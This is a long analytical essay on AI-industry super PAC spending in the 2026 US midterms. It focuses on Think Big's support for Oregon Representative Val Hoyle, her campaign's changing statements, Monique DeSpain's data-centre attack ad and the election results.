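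However, the filing may have the wrong name rather than the wrong district. Think Big was also advertising for Joseph Morelle, the Democratic congressman running in the 25th. The larger of the two misfiled payments has the same date, 2 June, as the payments for Morelle's ads, and the filing adds both to Morelle's running total of $357,785. If the money paid for Morelle's mail, Torres's total would fall to about $1.05 million. "Roughly $1.1 million" is a fair description in either case, and is nearly four times what Think Big spent on Hoyle.

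### Possible reasons for backing safe incumbents

Think Big spent about $2 million on three candidates who would probably have won without it. Eleven of the 16 Democrats it supported were sitting members of the House. Fox judged that one of them, Jimmy Panetta of California, faced no serious competition in either the primary or the general election. Think Big's main purpose was therefore probably not to change who won. Menendez is a partial exception, because his narrow win in 2024 gave a cautious donor some reason to guard against an upset.

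The only reason Leading the Future has given is that it wants a bipartisan coalition, which is consistent with its other affiliate's spending on Republicans. That explains why the group would back Democrats, but not why it picked these three out of more than 200 in the House. Endorsing three Democrats who had all called for AI regulation could also help it answer the charge that it opposes every rule, though no one at the group has said that this was why it chose them.

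Committee seats better explain the endorsements of Menendez and Torres. Menendez sits on the committee that would consider much of any national AI law and has already received his transparency bill. Torres sits on the one that handles AI in banking. It is natural to infer that Think Big considered these seats, but this is only an inference, and it does not explain the endorsement of Hoyle, who sat on neither committee.

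The group may also have wanted a friendly hearing for its lobbyists. *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026) makes this argument about other House Democrats. Goldstein reviewed campaign finance records for The Lever, an investigative newsroom, and found that the five members of the party's commission on AI had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. He concluded that the spending "seems intended to shape the party's policy response", particularly if Democrats won the House in November. None of the three Democrats endorsed in May was on the commission, but the same reasoning would apply to them, because a member in a safe seat may serve for decades and the party had a good chance of soon controlling the House and its legislation.

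The records Goldstein examined show who received money, but he inferred its purpose. To show that seeking access had worked, one would need evidence of meetings, or of members who softened their positions after the ads ran. Menendez, at least, showed no sign of softening in May, when he was still blaming data centres on air.

The spending may also have been aimed at other lawmakers. Michigan Public describes AI campaign money as partly a way of sending a message. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, told the Los Angeles Times that the AI groups were following the crypto industry, which had learned that "there's no substitute for building up political power". On this view, the $292,419 for Hoyle and the $8.16 million against Bores were part of the same effort. Members of Congress could see that the network helped some Democrats who wanted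 regulation and attacked one who had written a state law. This interpretation fits the spending well, but Kovacevich was an outside observer.

Finally, the group may have wanted some easy wins. Its results in the Illinois primaries in March were mixed, with Melissa Bean winning but Jesse Jackson Jr. losing after Think Big had spent $1.43 million on him. A long list of successful candidates helps a super PAC impress politicians, and backing favourites is the cheapest way to lengthen it. The $292,419 spent on Hoyle fits this explanation quite well, but the $1.1 million spent on Torres does not, because adding one safe seat to the list would not require that much. No statement from Leading the Future supports this motive, so it is the most speculative of those considered here.

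The explanation probably differs for each candidate. Torres already agreed with much of what the group wanted, and he had an established relationship with one of its two main funders through crypto. Menendez had a valuable committee seat and a recent electoral scare. Hoyle had neither, and she had called the group's favoured policy a backroom deal. Her campaign had filled out the questionnaire from Build American AI before the endorsement, and the answers may explain the choice better than her public record. Transformer reported that the questionnaire existed, but did not report the answers.

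## Hoyle's statements about the endorsement, in order

Hoyle and her spokesman, Edward Walrod, gave Transformer several different answers about the endorsement, probably within about three days. Hoyle published only the last version herself, in a post on X on 13 May 2026. Transformer's article is the only source for the earlier answers. Four months later, *AI Rankles Hoyle and DeSpain Rematch* (2026), by the political writer Randy Stapilus in The Corvallis Advocate, quoted Walrod's early remarks and linked to Transformer as the source.

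### Transformer and its funders

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes the newsletter Transformer and pays for journalists to cover AI at other news organisations. The newsletter's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports a good deal of AI safety research. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) states the newsletter's belief that AI could soon reshape society and might pose risks on the same scale. The newsletter's editor, Shakeel Hashim, previously led communications at the Center for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into reducing those risks.

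The AI industry has objected to Tarbell's funding before. In *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*, Roush (2025) recounts that OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about a story by a Tarbell fellow. OpenAI pointed out that one of Tarbell's funders was the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI and was mentioned in the story. In Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tarbell answered that it keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work. OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors, so Transformer was reporting on a group whose backers often disagree with Transformer's own funders about AI policy.

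This gives more reason to doubt Transformer's framing than its quotations. The newsletter itself described a "hasty reversal" and judged that Hoyle's first answer could reasonably be read as criticism of the super PAC. The quotations are better supported, since Hoyle's post on X repeats the last version almost word for word, and neither Stapilus nor Nathan Wilk, who interviewed her in September, reported any complaint that Transformer had misquoted her. The article also includes points in her favour, such as the possibility that her staff had made an honest mistake about the ads.

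### Dates

Axios reported the endorsement on Friday 8 May. Transformer's article is undated, but it places the Axios story in the previous week, so the article came out in the week of 11 May. Reletter's directory page for Transformer lists the article two days before the newsletter's next weekly briefing. If that briefing came out on Friday 15 May, the article appeared on Wednesday 13 May, the day of Hoyle's post.

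The post went up at 8:07 a.m. in Oregon (15:07 UTC), based on the time X encodes in each post's identification number, which appears in The Corvallis Advocate's link to the post. No source gives the hour the article was published, so it is unclear whether the post or the article came first.

Two weak clues suggest that the article came before Hoyle's post. She wrote that she wanted to be "crystal clear", which sounds like a response to a published story, and Transformer did not mention the post. But she already knew that a reporter had conflicting statements from her campaign, and she might have wanted to publish her final one before the story ran.

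The answer affects whether the post looks like damage control or an attempt to get ahead of the story, but it makes little difference to the order of the statements. Transformer's article already quotes the final version. The newsletter says it marks any later update to a story, and this article has no such mark. Hoyle's campaign had therefore settled on almost the exact wording before the article came out.

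### The first replies

Transformer began by asking Hoyle about the endorsement. She replied that AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people". She said her record spoke for itself and that she was "all for innovation, but not at the cost of people's well-being".

None of these remarks mentions Leading the Future, and they would have fit equally well in an answer about AI policy in general. The question she was answering made them sound critical, since a candidate who welcomes an endorsement usually begins by saying so.

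Walrod, the campaign's spokesman, was more direct. *Rep. Val Hoyle Wins OR-4 Primary* (2026), the campaign's 19 May press release, lists him as its contact. He told Transformer that Hoyle "did not seek out the endorsement" and learned of it only when the PAC announced it. He added that she did not actively seek support from people outside her district or from "groups that do not advance the common good". He also claimed that she had "one of the strongest records in Congress" on regulating AI to protect people.

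The phrase about the common good was the harshest thing anyone on Hoyle's side said about Leading the Future. Walrod did not say outright that it applied to the group, but he probably meant it to, since he was explaining why Hoyle had not sought the group's endorsement.

His claim about her record was generous, given how little of the work on AI she had led.

### The revised statements

Transformer then asked Leading the Future for comment and shortly afterwards received a new statement from Hoyle. She said, "I refuse to ignore industry and deny workers a seat at the table", and warned that workers without a seat "are on the menu". She called AI "a reality" and said she wanted to be one of the key people making sure "we are part of the conversation". She also said workers and consumers needed protection, and asked for "a broad federal framework based on common sense".

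The campaign revised this statement several more times. Transformer did not print the intermediate versions, so the phrases added or removed along the way are unknown. In the final version, Hoyle said that Leading the Future had endorsed her "because they are working to build a broader coalition around AI regulation." She added that she did not believe "we can put our heads in the sand and ignore the industry."

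| | First replies | Second statement | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Hoyle "did not seek out" its endorsement (Walrod) | Not mentioned in the quoted words | It is building "a broader coalition around AI regulation" |
| The industry | Innovation, but "not at the cost of people's well-being" | She refuses "to ignore industry" | "We" cannot "ignore the industry" |
| Rules | AI "must be regulated" | "a broad federal framework" | "clear federal regulations" |
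| Workers | AI must not "harm labor" | They need protection and a seat at the table | They must be "part of the conversation" |
| Other countries | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The US must not get "left behind" |

Every version includes the demand for regulation. The campaign's description of Leading the Future changed the most. At first the campaign said Hoyle had not asked for the group's support, and by the end she was giving a friendly explanation of its motives.

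Her language about workers also changed. The first reply was about harm to them, while the final version describes rules that would protect consumers and include workers in the discussion. Unions have traditionally demanded to be included, and the co-chairs of the Congressional Labor Caucus had made a similar demand in March. Hoyle's union supporters could well have preferred the later wording, even though it may look like a retreat. The post on X also has two sentences on the subject that Transformer did not quote from the final statement, including "I'm glad to be a voice at the table."

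Some of the language in Hoyle's revised statements resembles what Josh Vlasto had said on behalf of Leading the Future. He spoke of "a broad coalition of policymakers" and of a "national regulatory framework" that would win the race against China. Her revised statements refer to a broader coalition, a broad federal framework and the danger of the United States falling behind, none of which appear in her first reply.

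Her explanation of the group's motives also adds nothing to Vlasto's. The group had not said why it chose her, so she was either repeating its public account or relying on something it had told her privately. She also made that account sound better by referring to "a broader coalition around AI regulation", which leaves out the part of the programme that she had opposed. Vlasto's coalition was meant to pass one national framework, and Axios described the group's main goal as electing people who would prevent "a fragmented, state-by-state approach".

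### Walrod's claim about the money

Walrod also told Transformer that "we have not received any money from this PAC". He said the PAC had not spent anything on the campaign either, "to our knowledge or based on public disclosure", and added, "There's no finances to necessarily reject here." Transformer does not say when in the exchange he said this.

The claim that the campaign had received no money is almost certainly true, but any candidate with super PAC support could say the same, because super PACs can't legally contribute to candidates' campaigns.

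Walrod's claim about spending is true only in a very literal sense. He was referring to Leading the Future, and it was the group's affiliate, Think Big, that reported spending $292,419 on Hoyle. But Think Big gets about 98% of its money from Leading the Future, which someone asking whether a PAC has spent money on a candidate would normally want to know.

The weakest part of Walrod's statement is its appeal to public disclosure. Think Big had reported most of the spending on 8 May, and a 9 May version of Transformer's tracker listed the money under Hoyle's name. Anyone searching federal filings for Hoyle's name would have found it.

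He may still have made an honest mistake. A staff member who looked up Leading the Future's own filings would have found no spending on Hoyle. The Axios story that broke the news named the super PAC and some of its backers but did not mention Think Big. Think Big's name does not suggest a link to AI either, and an article that ArcaMax carried in June described the names of the AI super PACs as "nondescript". Transformer acknowledged that the campaign might have missed the connection. Hoyle's staff quite possibly knew about the ads but did not know that the same people were behind the endorsement.

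That explanation is plausible for a small campaign in the last days before a primary. It does not excuse the mention of public disclosure, which implied that someone had checked. The ads had been public for days, and the reporter asking the questions worked for a newsletter that tracked the ads.

Walrod was right that the campaign had nothing to send back, but Hoyle could still have told voters she did not want the ads. By treating this as a financial matter, he avoided the question of whether she wanted the group's support.

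In September, when DeSpain was attacking her over the ads, Hoyle told Wilk, in the OPB report, that she had taken no money from AI companies and did not control independent expenditures in her race. This answer was more accurate than Walrod's statement, which denied that the spending took place.

### The questionnaire

Walrod told Transformer that the endorsement came after Hoyle completed a candidate questionnaire from Build American AI, the nonprofit that Leading the Future funds. This makes it harder to assess his statement that she "did not seek out" the endorsement.

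Interest groups use such questionnaires to find out where candidates stand before deciding whom to help. The rival network does this too. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that Public First Action was asking candidates for their positions on AI, with millions of dollars at stake for those who gave the answers it wanted. A campaign manager who gets such a form from an advocacy group in an election year can guess that it might lead to support.

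Whether Hoyle "sought" the endorsement depends on facts that neither side has made public. If the form said that Leading the Future would use the answers to choose whom to endorse, then filling it out was a kind of application, and Walrod's first statement was misleading. If the form came only under Build American AI's name and didn't mention endorsements, her campaign may have treated it as one of the many policy surveys that campaigns receive and junior staff often fill out. In that case his statement was fair, and the news on 8 May could have been a surprise. The form might also have mentioned possible support in general terms, which would make his statement partly misleading.

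Even on the most generous of these assumptions, the first statement left out the relevant fact that Hoyle's campaign had told the group's nonprofit arm what she thought about AI. Walrod presented the endorsement as something Hoyle had played no part in. Nothing public contradicts his other claim, that she did not know about the endorsement until the group announced it.

Hoyle's questionnaire answers could show whether her position had begun to change before any reporter called, as well as who approached whom. Build American AI has opposed state-level rules, as the progressive news site Common Dreams reported, so its questionnaire would very probably have asked about preemption. If Hoyle repeated her objections from November, Leading the Future endorsed her despite them. A softer answer would mean that her position had already begun to change.

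### Whether Leading the Future contacted the campaign

The first revised statement came shortly after Transformer approached Leading the Future, which raises the suspicion that someone at the group then called Hoyle's campaign to complain.

Transformer's editorial standards make this easier to believe, because they require reporters who write a critical piece to put the claims to the people concerned in advance. If the reporter did so here, Leading the Future would have learned that a candidate it had just endorsed was distancing herself from it days before her primary. That would have given it a reason to call and something specific to complain about. The similarities between Hoyle's new wording and Vlasto's also support this account.

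But each of these facts has other explanations. Vlasto's remarks had been public since 8 May, so Hoyle's staff could have borrowed from them without talking to anyone. Hoyle or a senior adviser might have read the first replies after Walrod sent them and found them too hostile. The campaign might have remembered or found the questionnaire and realised that "did not seek" would look bad once it came out. Transformer may have asked follow-up questions that made the campaign reconsider. The line about the menu, the most memorable in the new statement, is nothing like Vlasto's language.

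Transformer reported only the sequence of events and did not claim that the two sides had spoken. "Shortly after" could mean ten minutes or most of a day. No message, phone record or account from someone involved has come out to show that there was contact. I think contact is more likely than not because the timing fits so neatly, but the evidence is circumstantial.

A call about a press statement would probably have been legal, because the coordination rules concern a campaign's involvement in making ads, and Think Big had already made and placed its ads for Hoyle. The call would matter politically because it would mean the group had got a member of Congress to change what she told the press.

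### The "federal framework" and preemption

Hoyle had called preemption an "outrageous" overreach six months earlier, so her request for "a broad federal framework" could look like a change of policy. The phrase is close to the industry's, and Build American AI uses "framework" to mean the White House document, which would override state laws.

Her words do not commit her to that, and the letter she signed in November called for federal legislation while opposing preemption. People who want a compromise also treat federal regulation and preemption as separate. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* discusses a proposal by the writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, under which AI safety advocates would accept broad preemption in return for federal rules on the most advanced models. That exchange would make no sense if federal regulation already implied preemption.

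The final version also drops "framework", a word Leading the Future favours, and asks for "clear federal regulations that protect consumers", which sounds somewhat stricter. If the group did influence the revisions, the final one still left out that word.

Hoyle did not mention state laws in any of the quoted statements, although her opposition to preemption was her clearest disagreement with Leading the Future and would have been the simplest way to show her independence. Her first reply was about regulation in general. The revisions added the word "federal", which shifted her emphasis towards the part of the subject on which she and the group could agree.

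Her later statements suggest that she had not changed sides. In September she told Wilk that she wanted federal legislation "quickly", that the industry also wanted clarity, and that "they don't agree with all of my positions". She said the bills she had co-sponsored or voted for included the House version of Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Leading the Future's donors would probably dislike more than almost any other bill. The November letter had left room for a bargain over preemption, and her statements in May neither ruled one out nor promised one.

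### Whether Hoyle reversed herself

Transformer's headline said that Hoyle had distanced herself from the group and "then backtracked". The case for this rests mostly on Walrod, who first said that she had not sought the endorsement and did not look for help from groups that fail to advance the common good. Within days, Hoyle said publicly that the same group wanted to build a coalition for regulation and that ignoring the industry would be a mistake. No one has reported anything that happened in between to improve her opinion of Leading the Future. The campaign also kept rewriting the new statement, which suggests that it was still looking for an acceptable position on the endorsement.

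A defender of Hoyle would answer that she never rejected the endorsement, since a candidate can accept support she did not seek. Hoyle's own first comments did not mention the group, and she had said from the start that she favoured innovation. She asked for regulation that protected people both before and after Transformer contacted Leading the Future. On this account, the campaign was unprepared for the question and answered it clumsily at first, then more fully.

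The two sides disagree mainly about how much weight to give Walrod's words. I think it is too lenient to count only Hoyle's own statements, in which she went from not mentioning the group to speaking well of it, a change but hardly a reversal. A spokesman's job is to speak for the candidate, and Hoyle did not correct Walrod or say that he had gone too far. Readers would have concluded from the first replies that she did not want to be associated with Leading the Future, and from the post on X that she was content to be.

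"Backtracked" fairly describes Hoyle's attitude to Leading the Future, but it is a poor description of her policy. It is true, as argued in her defence, that her demands on AI barely changed, but Transformer had asked her about the endorsement, and her answer to that did change.

Stapilus, who had more distance from the exchange, was less interested in the change than in how vague Hoyle's resulting position was. He thought the outside spending did not look like "a full-throated alliance", and cited Walrod's early remarks as though they still stood. He wrote that the post in which Hoyle had promised to be crystal clear "still sounds like keeping one foot in both sides of the argument."

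## The endorsement in Oregon's primary and general elections

Hoyle won the Democratic primary on 19 May 2026 with 75.2% of the vote. Melissa Bird took 21.7% and Daniel Bahlen 2.5%. The next day, Maldonado reported an early count of about 77% for Hoyle and 19% for Bird.

Hoyle's win by more than 50 points does not prove that Democrats did not mind the endorsement. She was the strong favourite before Leading the Future endorsed her, and few of them can have known about it. Bird had almost no money to spread the news, and the story of Hoyle's changing statements appeared in a specialist newsletter, while Think Big was sending voters ads and text messages supporting her.

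Many people may also have voted too early to react to Hoyle's final statement, which she posted on 13 May, six days before voting ended. Oregon votes by mail, and the state had begun sending out ballots two weeks earlier, on 29 April. It is unclear how many voters had returned their ballots by 13 May.

Voters who did hear about the endorsement had others to weigh against it. The Oregon Working Families Party, a small party on the left, supported Bird. But Senator Bernie Sanders and the Oregon AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, backed Hoyle. Their support would have reassured many of the Democrats most likely to object to money from AI investors.

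Hoyle did less well in the ballots counted last, winning 70% to Bird's 27% of the roughly 28,000 Democratic votes added after the evening of 20 May. Differences in counting speed or voter age are likelier explanations for the drop than a reaction to the news, although this group probably includes more people who voted after 13 May. Counties finish counting at different speeds, and a slow count around Bird's home city of Corvallis would have produced the same pattern. Late voters also tend to be younger, which often helps a challenger on the left.

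### DeSpain's television ad

The endorsement reached a much larger audience on 15 September, when Monique DeSpain, the Republican nominee, released her first television ad of the general election, which was about data centres and AI money. Whole Community News' *DeSpain TV spot hits Hoyle on data centers* (2026) carries the campaign's release with the full script.

The ad opens with shots of Oregon's forests, rivers and homes, and a narrator warns that "big tech sees land to develop, water to consume, power to burn." She says that Hoyle, like Oregon's Democratic governor, Tina Kotek, has "taken thousands from the AI companies driving the data center boom." She adds that the companies get "massive tax breaks" and "we get higher bills," and that DeSpain "hasn't taken a dime from big tech."

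In the release, DeSpain called the matter "political corruption, plain and simple" and said Hoyle had taken "more than $275,000 from the big tech companies". In return, she said, the companies got "a congresswoman who answers their calls".

Data centres were one of the few issues on which DeSpain, a Republican in a Democratic district, could attack Hoyle from a position that most Democrats shared. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) cites a late-August survey of 1,000 people by the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, in which 65% said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community, including 76% of Democrats and 71% of independents. DeSpain had lost to Hoyle by nearly eight points in 2024 and needed votes from both groups.

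### Checking the claims about money

DeSpain's figure comes from an 8 May filing in which Think Big disclosed $275,555 of spending for Hoyle. The figure was slightly too low, since Think Big's total soon rose to $292,419.

Her description of the money was wrong, because Think Big spent it independently on its own ads and messages and none of it went to Hoyle's campaign. A viewer who heard that a politician had "taken thousands" would naturally assume a donation. OPB explained the distinction when it covered the ad, and a Randy Stapilus column in The Corvallis Advocate rated the claim "Sort of".

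The phrase "the AI companies" is also imprecise. Leading the Future's main donors, whose money paid for Think Big's ads, are individuals and a venture capital firm with a large financial interest in AI and the data centres it needs. "AI investors and executives" would have been accurate and almost as damaging.

DeSpain's release links to the Axios story of 8 May to support the claim. The story correctly reported that an AI-funded group supported Hoyle, but it contained no evidence that she had received the group's money.

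The accusation of a bargain has the least support. DeSpain's release does not name any vote, bill or meeting in which Hoyle helped the industry, and it does not connect her to the tax breaks in the ad. The best evidence for DeSpain's remark about answering calls would have been the events of May, which the ad omits. Hoyle's campaign began speaking more warmly of Leading the Future that month, shortly after a reporter contacted the group. Even if someone from the group did call, that would explain only a change to a press statement, and DeSpain was alleging corruption.

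An accurate version of the ad could have said that a group funded by AI investors spent $292,000 to help Hoyle, that her spokesman at first kept his distance from the group, and that she then explained its support in friendly terms. Hoyle would have found this harder to answer than a claim she could truthfully deny. But a 30-second ad has little room to explain the difference between a super PAC and a campaign.

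DeSpain's boast about her own record also depends on what counts as taking money. If outside spending counts, no candidate can promise to take none, because candidates can't refuse independent expenditures. If only contributions count, the $292,419 is not part of the case against Hoyle.

As for direct contributions, Hoyle told the radio station KLCC that she had not accepted any money from AI tech companies. This is her own account, and Stapilus wrote only that she "may not have" taken money from big tech. A proper check would involve looking for contributions from the companies' political action committees and executives, and deciding which companies count. Amazon and Microsoft run many data centres and sell AI services, but a candidate might not think of them as "AI companies". Hoyle's denial is also narrower than a promise to take no corporate PAC money, which Bird had made an issue in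 the primary.

### Hoyle's reply and the Ratepayer Protection Act

Hoyle gave the interview to KLCC on Thursday 17 September, two days after the ad came out. She called DeSpain "desperate" and said, "Nobody is going to buy my vote". She also said she had co-sponsored or voted for several bills on AI and data centres, of which KLCC named two very different ones.

When a data centre needs new power lines or substations, a utility may spread the cost across all its customers' electricity bills. The Ratepayer Protection Act would direct states to consider standards that make data centres pay for these upgrades. States would have to begin considering the standards within a year of the bill becoming law and finish within two, but they could decide to change nothing. The bill would also put into law parts of a voluntary pledge drawn up by the White House and signed by more than 300 utilities, technology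 companies and others.

The House passed the bill by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September, the day before Hoyle's interview. Roll Call names the three Democrats who voted no, and Hoyle is not among them, so she either voted for the bill or missed the vote. She very probably voted for it, since she cited it a day later as part of her record. She is less likely to have co-sponsored it, because only seven Democrats did.

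Nearly every member of the House voted the same way, so little can be inferred from the vote about any one of them. Many of the Republican co-sponsors were in close races and could cite the bill to voters angry about data centres. Allison Clements, a former member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, thought the bill useful as a sign of bipartisan support but expected its direct effects to be "more limited".

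Senate Democrats blocked the bill because it was voluntary. On 30 September a motion to take it up won 57 of the 60 votes it needed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted a law requiring data centres to cover their costs. Hoyle, also a Democrat, had cited the bill two weeks earlier in response to an attack about data centres.

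Hoyle could still use the vote to answer part of DeSpain's ad, which blamed data centres for higher bills, by saying she had supported legislation on that problem. But the legislation would not have regulated AI, and it posed no real threat to Leading the Future's donors, since many technology companies had already signed the pledge behind it.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

The other bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would do far more. It was written by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, or a system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would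 ban developing or deploying either kind. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

The bill would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before building a system and get its approval before releasing the system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the pause would not cover all AI systems.

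Hoyle could not have voted for this bill, or formally co-sponsored it by the day of her KLCC interview. On 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office called it "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The sponsors unveiled the text on 23 September, six days after the interview, and it did not yet have a bill number.

This may be only a matter of timing. Members of Congress often agree to co-sponsor a bill before it is introduced, and Hoyle may have made Casar such a promise and described it as already done. KLCC paraphrased this part of her answer, so her own words may have been more careful. Sanders had endorsed her, which makes her support for his bill more plausible. But the September announcement and the summary name only Sanders and Casar, so they do not confirm that Hoyle signed on.

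If she did, it is the strongest evidence that the outside spending had not bought her loyalty. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules, but this bill would halt the most advanced work at OpenAI, whose president was one of the group's largest donors, and people who continued that work could go to prison. Nothing in Hoyle's earlier record was nearly as restrictive.

Supporting the bill carried little risk for her, though. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. A member could back it in September without expecting to vote on it before the election. A bill that Leading the Future opposed and that had a real chance of passing would be a harder test, as would one that replaced state AI laws with federal rules.

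### The charge that Hoyle flip-flopped

DeSpain did not withdraw anything after Hoyle's reply. In a statement to KLCC, she argued that Hoyle had flip-flopped on AI and data centres and was out of touch with her constituents.

The charge has some basis on AI, since statements from May show that Hoyle's campaign changed its attitude to Leading the Future within days. It fits her policy positions less well, because by September she was, if anything, asking for more regulation than before. There is no sign of a reversal on data centres. She had defended states' right to make their own AI rules, and her reported support for the ratepayer bill is consistent with that, because the bill leaves the decision to the states.

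In the same statement, DeSpain proposed letting communities turn down data centres they do not want. This is close to what Bird had told Democrats in the spring, but it fits awkwardly with the record of DeSpain's party in Washington. House Republicans had voted for the 2025 moratorium, which critics said would have blocked local limits on data centres, whereas Hoyle had opposed preemption. The two candidates were therefore closer on local control than the ad implied.

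Stapilus was more critical of DeSpain than of Hoyle. He began his column by saying that a candidate who attacks an opponent's stance should have "a firm and visible position" of her own. He found that DeSpain did not explain in her ad what she would do about AI or data centres, and that she seemed not to mention either subject on her website or in her formal candidate statement. In her statement on the economy, she wrote that prosperity "requires government to get out of the way", which he thought hard to reconcile with strong limits on AI. He also noted that President Trump, the leader of her party, supported unrestricted AI development as fiercely as anyone.

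The columnist criticised Hoyle for trying to take both sides, and concluded that neither candidate had been very clear, though most others in Oregon had done no better. This seems fair to DeSpain, except for her remarks on local control. It is also fair to Hoyle's post of 13 May, the only one of her own statements he quoted, but he did not discuss the bills she had cited to KLCC. If Hoyle did support the bill to ban superintelligence, she had taken a very clear position and he gave her too little credit. But she had done little to publicise that position, which would have answered both DeSpain's ad and his complaint.

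### The November result

Hoyle led DeSpain by 54% to 43% on election night, and the fuller count barely changed this.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Val Hoyle (Democrat) | 195,862 (51.7%) | 184,368 (53.7%) |
| Monique DeSpain (Republican) | 166,430 (43.9%) | 146,869 (42.7%) |
| Justin Filip (Pacific Green) | 10,315 (2.7%) | 12,068 (3.5%) |
| Hoyle's lead | 7.8 points | 10.9 points |

The same two main candidates ran both times, and Hoyle's lead grew by about three points even though DeSpain attacked her over AI money in the autumn. Her larger lead doesn't show that the ad had no effect, because 2026 was a good year for Democrats almost everywhere. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes major Republican losses even in deep red states, and Republicans were about to lose their Senate majority.

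Oregon's other House races give a better comparison, since they took place in the same state on the same day. Across all six districts, the Democratic lead grew from about 11 points in 2024 to about 18. Part of that growth came from a fall in votes for smaller parties, so a safer comparison uses only the votes for Democrats and Republicans. The Democratic share of those votes rose from 55.8% to 59.2% statewide, a gain of 3.4 points, while Hoyle's share rose from 54.1% to 55.7%, a gain of 1.6 points.

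Hoyle improved about half as much as her party did statewide. Results varied considerably between districts for local reasons, so this gap may not mean that DeSpain's attacks worked. In the 1st District, Suzanne Bonamici gained only about half a point on the same measure, while Janelle Bynum gained almost four in the 5th. Bynum had won her seat from the Republicans in 2024 and was now running as the incumbent, which usually helps. Hoyle had been the incumbent both times and could expect no such boost.

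Even if the ad caused all of Hoyle's shortfall, which is very unlikely, the effect would have been small. A difference of 1.8 points in the two-party vote amounts to about 6,000 people choosing DeSpain over Hoyle, and Hoyle won by about 37,500 votes. The comparison cannot rule out a larger effect that something else offset, such as Hoyle's fundraising advantage. By mid-October she had raised $1.65 million to DeSpain's $922,000.

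The ad was also part of a broader attack. OPB's *Democratic incumbent Val Hoyle ahead in race* (2026) describes how DeSpain repeatedly called Hoyle corrupt and a career politician, citing Hoyle's late disclosures of stock trades and past donations from La Mota, a cannabis company caught up in scandal. That election-night account does not mention AI. Voters who thought Hoyle was too close to donors had several possible reasons, and separating them would take polling in the district from before and after the ad, not just vote totals.

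Filip, who opposed Hoyle from the left, gained about 1,750 votes even though turnout fell. Left-wing voters who disliked the AI money could have voted for him in protest, but other factors can explain his small gain. He had been criticising Hoyle over arms for Israel and help for the district's poorest residents, and the Libertarian who won 1.5% in 2024 was no longer on the ballot.

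## How other candidates and voters responded to AI-industry money in 2026

Hoyle would probably have won both her elections without help from AI investors, so her results are a poor guide to how voters regard it. Some other races in 2026 were closer, and in several of them the candidates argued openly about AI-industry money.

### The spring primaries

AI and crypto groups spent heavily on Illinois's March primaries, which had unusually many open seats. Think Big supported two former members of Congress: Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost.

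The effect of AI money on either result is hard to determine. Elect Chicago Women, a group aligned with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, also supported Bean, spending $9.8 million on her and one other candidate, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers*. Jackson was attempting a comeback after a prison sentence for misusing campaign funds, which may have mattered more to voters than who paid for his ads.

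The ads only occasionally referred to AI or crypto. They mostly promised to fight President Trump and support liberal policies, Fortune (2026) reported, but the spending still became a "lightning rod" in the Illinois races. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, spent more than $10 million against Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic nomination for the Senate. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, an article on her site Citation Needed, White (2026) recalls that it was unclear at the time whether such defeats were the start of a backlash against technology money or the groups had simply picked strong opponents.

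Paul Kendrick, who was running for the Illinois House, told the Chicago Tribune that he did not want the support of Making Our Tomorrow, a state committee that Meta funds. Transformer wrote that the committee's support had become toxic in the state's legislative races. Kendrick's is the clearest refusal of AI-industry money by any candidate in 2026, but Making Our Tomorrow has no formal connection to Leading the Future.

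Leading the Future did better among Republicans. Its candidates won all three Republican primaries it entered in Texas and North Carolina in March, and in May it spent $1.1 million in Georgia helping two more win nominations for safe House seats, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*. Outside money of any kind seemed to carry less stigma in Republican primaries. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky, for instance, attacked the pro-Israel groups spending against him and still lost.

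### Demands that endorsees refuse the money

On 15 April the Tech Oversight Project and its allies sent the letter asking five House Democrats to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement. The five were Yvette Clarke of New York, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, Jimmy Gomez and Sam Liccardo of California, and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

Much of the letter was about President Trump. It called the super PAC's funders "Donald Trump's biggest backers" and accused them of profiting from work for the immigration agency ICE. The press release, Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), presents a choice between the public and "a Trump-aligned industry". This was a shrewd appeal to Democrats, since a member undecided about preemption might still not want to share donors with Trump. It also makes the later reaction harder to interpret, because a Democrat who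 rejected the money might have been rejecting Trump's donors and not the AI industry.

None of the five seems to have done what the letter asked. In mid-May, four weeks after the letter, Transformer wrote that Hoyle would have been the first endorsee to distance herself publicly from Leading the Future. No endorsee is known to have refused the group's support after that.

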